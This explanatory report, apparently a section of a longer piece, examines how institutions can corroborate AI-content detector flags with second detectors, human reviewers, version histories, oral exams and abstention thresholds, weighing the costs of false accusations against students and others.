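| Use | No detector | One detector | Act if either flags | Act if both flag | Both flag, correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering bulk data | 240 | 32 | 18 | 46 | 44 |
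| Labelling content | 100 | 55 | 91 | 19 | 23 |
| Accusing students | 100 | 901 | 1,774 | 28 | 115 |
| Court evidence | 10 | 100 | 197 | 3 | 13 |

A developer filtering data should remove a page if either detector flags it, because missed AI pages cause most of the harm. A university should require flags from both detectors, but even if the correlation between the two detectors is only 0.1, punishing students flagged by both does more harm than using no detector.

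### How much detectors' errors overlap

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* has the best measurement of how often two detectors wrongly flag the same human text. The open Pangram model and Binoculars, which work on different principles, jointly flagged 5,278 of 1.77 million English and bilingual pages from before 2022. If their errors were independent, they would have jointly flagged about 5,422, so the correlation was almost zero. Binoculars flagged about 3% of these pages, so requiring both detectors to flag a page would have removed about 97% of the open model's false flags.

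Independence is not enough, though. Requiring agreement from a program that flagged 3% of pages at random would also remove 97% of the false flags, but it would remove 97% of the correct ones too. Binoculars may not have done much better, since its estimated catch rate on real web pages was almost the same as its false-positive rate.

The result may also not carry over to student essays. The open model's false flags clustered on sites with particular templates, which essays mostly lack. Without templates, its remaining false flags might come from formulaic prose, which can also trigger Binoculars. Page length may have hidden some overlap too, because the open model did worse on long pages and Binoculars on short ones, whereas essays for one assignment are all about the same length. Even if the detectors' errors were independent, agreement would help little for some writers. At the 61% false-positive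 rate in the 2023 test of non-native writers that Do summarises, two such detectors would both flag 37% of essays.

A university can measure how often two detectors wrongly flag the same essay by running both on the same old essays. On 3,000 essays, two detectors with 1% false-positive rates would both flag about 0.3 essays on average if their errors were independent, and about 3.3 if their errors had a correlation of 0.1.

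On AI text, the two detectors in the web study tended to miss the same items, with a correlation of 0.27 on one benchmark and 0.18 on another. The overlap was greater between two detectors from the same developer, Pangram 4 and the open Pangram model, whose misses had correlations of 0.35 to 0.56. When detectors tend to miss the same items, a second unflagged result gives less reassurance than it would if their misses were independent.

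Humanizers weaken corroboration further. Karr and colleagues measured agreement between Pangram and GPTZero on research abstracts in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Abstracts | Kappa before humanizing | Kappa after humanizing |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2015 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 2023–2025 | 0.54 | 0.22 |

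These figures pool original abstracts with AI versions, so some of the earlier agreement comes from both detectors being right. They don't measure whether the detectors' false positives overlap, because neither detector flagged any of the older originals. A rule requiring both detectors to flag a text would have caught at most 3.4% of the recent AI versions after they were humanized.

Chatbots used as image detectors share even more of their errors. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, tested four of them on 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in civil disputes, such as pictures of damaged goods and receipts, and 1,200 AI-made counterparts. All four missed the same 38.8% of the fakes, compared with 9.9% if their errors had been independent. Together they caught about 61%, only slightly more than the 58% the best one caught alone.

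### How well people judge

In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, five admissions officers rated essays on a scale from "very likely human" to "very likely AI". Their ratings had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers did not know who had written the essays, so they used GPTZero's labels as the answer key, and GPTZero's errors affect the figure.

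The officers saw about equal numbers of AI and human essays, and 67.8% of those they leaned towards calling AI had an AI label, so their suspicion has a likelihood ratio of only about 2. If a detector's flag has made it 91% likely that AI wrote an essay, an officer's agreement raises the probability to about 95%, and disagreement lowers it only to about 81%. The officers also leaned towards AI on roughly a third of the human essays, so a reviewer this accurate would clear about seven of every ten innocent students the detector flags. A 1% false-positive rate is acceptable only if an inquiry clears about nine of every ten.

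People who often write with chatbots can do much better. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked five such people to judge 300 English non-fiction articles, half of them AI-made. Their majority vote misjudged only one article, which was AI-made. Four people with little such experience, who judged 60 of the articles, did about as well as guessing. They wrongly flagged about half of the human articles as AI-made but rated their confidence at 4 out of 5.

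The experts' result depends on combining their judgments as a panel. Individually, they wrongly flagged an average of 5.6% of human articles, 56 times the 0.1% ceiling for accusations. The panel wrongly flagged none of 150, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 2%. One expert caught at least 87% of the AI articles in each of the first three rounds but only 17% when the articles came from a newer model, OpenAI's o1-pro, so a university would have to keep testing its readers as models change. The human articles came from professional publications, so the panel could be less accurate on student essays, especially those by non-native writers.

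Human judgment also has its own biases. *BAID* (2025) cites research in which readers more often suspected Asian and Hispanic writers of using AI when they believed the writers were domestic students.

Photographs are harder for people to review. The 136 untrained people in the study by Tan and colleagues rejected 35.8% of the real photographs and missed 34.6% of the fakes. They rejected 51.3% of real receipts, often because of creases or warped paper. On images from the two strongest generators, they did no better than guessing. In this test, none of the chatbots flagged a real photograph, so asking an untrained person to confirm a chatbot's flags would have removed correct flags without preventing any false ones.

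Pooling several people's judgments helps if they make different mistakes. In *Warning*, a 2023 experiment on fake speech, individual listeners had an AUC of about 0.74, while their averaged judgments had an AUC of about 0.95. Voice cloning has improved since then.

### Reviewers who have already seen the score

A reviewer who knows the detector's score may just go along with it. None of the studies described here tests this with AI-text detectors, but experiments on similar tasks give some evidence.

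Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a wrong mark of 5 out of 10. They told some teachers that the mark came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI. Each answer was labelled "correct" or "incorrect", so teachers could work out the fair mark. When the fair mark was 8, teachers' revised marks were 22% further from it if they thought an AI, rather than a colleague, had given the 5. When the fair mark was 2, the source made no clear difference. The unfairly harsh mark is the closer parallel to a false flag, because both hurt a student who did nothing wrong.

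Other experiments found that people trusted the machine too little. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people judged whether statements were lies, helped by a model that was right about 90% of the time. They overrode it so often that they were right only 76% of the time.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings when they were not. An instructor reviewing a flagged essay could make the second mistake. If formulaic prose triggered the detector, the instructor may notice the same prose and count it as a separate reason for suspicion.

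Reviewers can avoid copying the detector's score by judging the text before they see the score. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a procedure in which a person and a machine judge separately and a second person decides when they disagree. Using more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, including one on deepfakes, they estimated that this procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the machine's answer. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

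But the procedure was about 12 points less accurate when the machine was wrong. Tie-breakers rejected a wrong machine verdict only 47% of the time, while people who stuck to their own judgment after seeing the machine's advice rejected it 80% of the time. People often misjudge the same cases the machine does. A false flag is a case the machine got wrong, so a university that wants to protect innocent students should not let the detector's verdict and one tie-breaker outvote a reader who believes the student.

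### Evidence beyond the text

A document's version history can show a text growing sentence by sentence. KQED describes how Google Docs saves versions every few minutes, so a pasted essay appears all at once. A student can defeat this check by retyping a chatbot's answer. Honest students may have no history because they wrote on paper or offline, or pasted the final text from another program. Reading the histories also takes instructors a lot of time.

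A missing version history is strong evidence of AI use only if nearly every honest student has one. Suppose 80% of students who submit AI text lack a convincing history. If 10% of honest students also lack one, its absence has a likelihood ratio of 8. If half of honest students lack one, the ratio is only 1.6. A university can strengthen the evidence by telling students in advance to write in a program that saves versions and by giving everyone access to one.

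Drafts help only if the people deciding the case give them weight. *AI and academic misconduct*, a set of case summaries from the student ombudsman for England and Wales (OIA), describes a postgraduate who supplied sources and earlier versions of an essay, but the university still upheld the allegation. The essay also cited works that did not exist, which both sides could check without a detector. The student said these citations were recording errors.

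An oral examination can show whether a student understands the work, but not who worded it. A student who studies a chatbot's essay carefully may pass, and an honest one may fail because of nerves, weak spoken English or a long delay. In one case, an international student who failed said that the long delay since submission had affected their recall. The OIA found the complaint justified. Some students cannot take part at all. The OIA describes a recently bereaved autistic student with anxiety and depression who told the university that they could not attend a disciplinary panel and offered planning notes instead. The panel found against the student.

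Examiners can also misunderstand the answers. *Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) describes a student writing in a second language who told examiners about looking up synonyms on Google. The panel treated this as a confession to paraphrasing with AI, and the ombudsman partly upheld the student's complaint. A clear admission is much better evidence. In another case, a student admitted to examiners to using AI for a dissertation without acknowledging it, and the OIA rejected the student's complaint.

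Provenance data can show that a particular tool made or edited an image, or that a camera recorded it, but its absence proves little. Tan and colleagues point out that not every commercial generator marks its output, that people can run unmarked open models on their own computers, and that slightly repainting an image with a second model removes a watermark. People who have older phones, or only a copy from a messaging app, may be unable to supply a signed original. Ordinary text usually has no provenance data once someone copies it.

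An appeal is useful only if it adds new evidence or a new decision-maker. It also helps only people who know about the flag and are able to appeal. If a third of wrongly flagged people appeal and 90% of them succeed, 70% of the wrong flags still stand. The OIA's *Casework note* says that complaints about AI remain few, which could mean that universities make few mistakes or that few students take their cases that far.

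### Leaving some items without a verdict

An institution can set two thresholds, leave items below the lower one alone, act on items above the upper one, and give no verdict on those in between. Withholding a verdict is useful if those items then get a better check.

The cost ratio r determines how wide the band should be. As before, if p is the probability that an item is AI-made, flagging it has an expected harm of (1 − p) × r and leaving it alone an expected harm of p. Suppose that a review always reaches the right answer and costs as much as k missed AI items. It is the best choice when k is less than either harm:

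k < p < 1 − k / r

If k is 0.2, a platform with a cost ratio of 5 should review items that are between 20% and 96% likely to be AI-made. For accusations, with a ratio of 99, the range is 20% to 99.8%, so almost every flag needs review before anyone is accused. No item is worth reviewing once k reaches r / (r + 1), where r is the cost ratio. For filtering, where r is 1, review is worthwhile only if it costs less than half the harm of one missed page. These ranges assume error-free review, and reviewers' mistakes narrow them.

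Mid-scale scores are a poor way to find doubtful items. In the study by Karr and colleagues, only about 5% of recent abstracts that AI had rewritten scored between 0.4 and 0.6 on Pangram, and about 1% did on GPTZero. Most edited texts scored near one end of the scale, although they are the hardest to judge under many rules. An institution can instead withhold a verdict on kinds of material on which it has not tested the detector, such as very short answers or text in another language.

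Disagreement between detectors is a better signal. If AI wrote a tenth of the essays and exactly one of the two independent detectors in the earlier example flags an essay, that essay is about as likely to be human-written as AI-written. Chatbots are little help here because they rarely report uncertainty. In the photograph study, they answered "unsure" in 9 of 5,600 responses (0.16%), compared with 5.4% for people.

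### Which checks each use can afford

Having people check every page is too expensive when a developer filters a web crawl. A panel of five expert readers in the 2025 experiment cost about $14 per article, and a crawl has over a billion pages. The developer can instead add a second inexpensive detector and pay people to read a random sample of the removed pages from each language or type of site. Reading the sample won't correct errors on the pages outside it, but it can show where wrongful removals are most common.

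Platforms can check provenance data first, let creators correct labels, and save human review for a small share of flags, such as those on posts that reach many people or those that lead to penalties like lost income. Showing reviewers a detector's score may help, but not enough to make the result reliable. *Diverse Misinformation* (2022) summarises earlier work in which people looking for deepfakes were right 66% of the time alone and 73% after seeing a model's estimate.

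A university has few enough cases to check each one properly. An instructor can examine the drafts, talk to the student soon after submission, and ask a colleague to read the essay without knowing the detector's score. Someone who took no part in the original decision should hear any appeal. These checks take staff time and put innocent students under strain, so a university whose detector produces many false flags should first raise the threshold or stop using the detector.

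Courts require corroboration whether or not anyone uses a detector. A witness can say where a recording came from, and an examiner can inspect the phone that made it. This evidence does not depend on the traces a detector looks for, so it can correct errors that a second program may not. A party who cannot afford an examiner, or whose original device is gone, may have only the witness.
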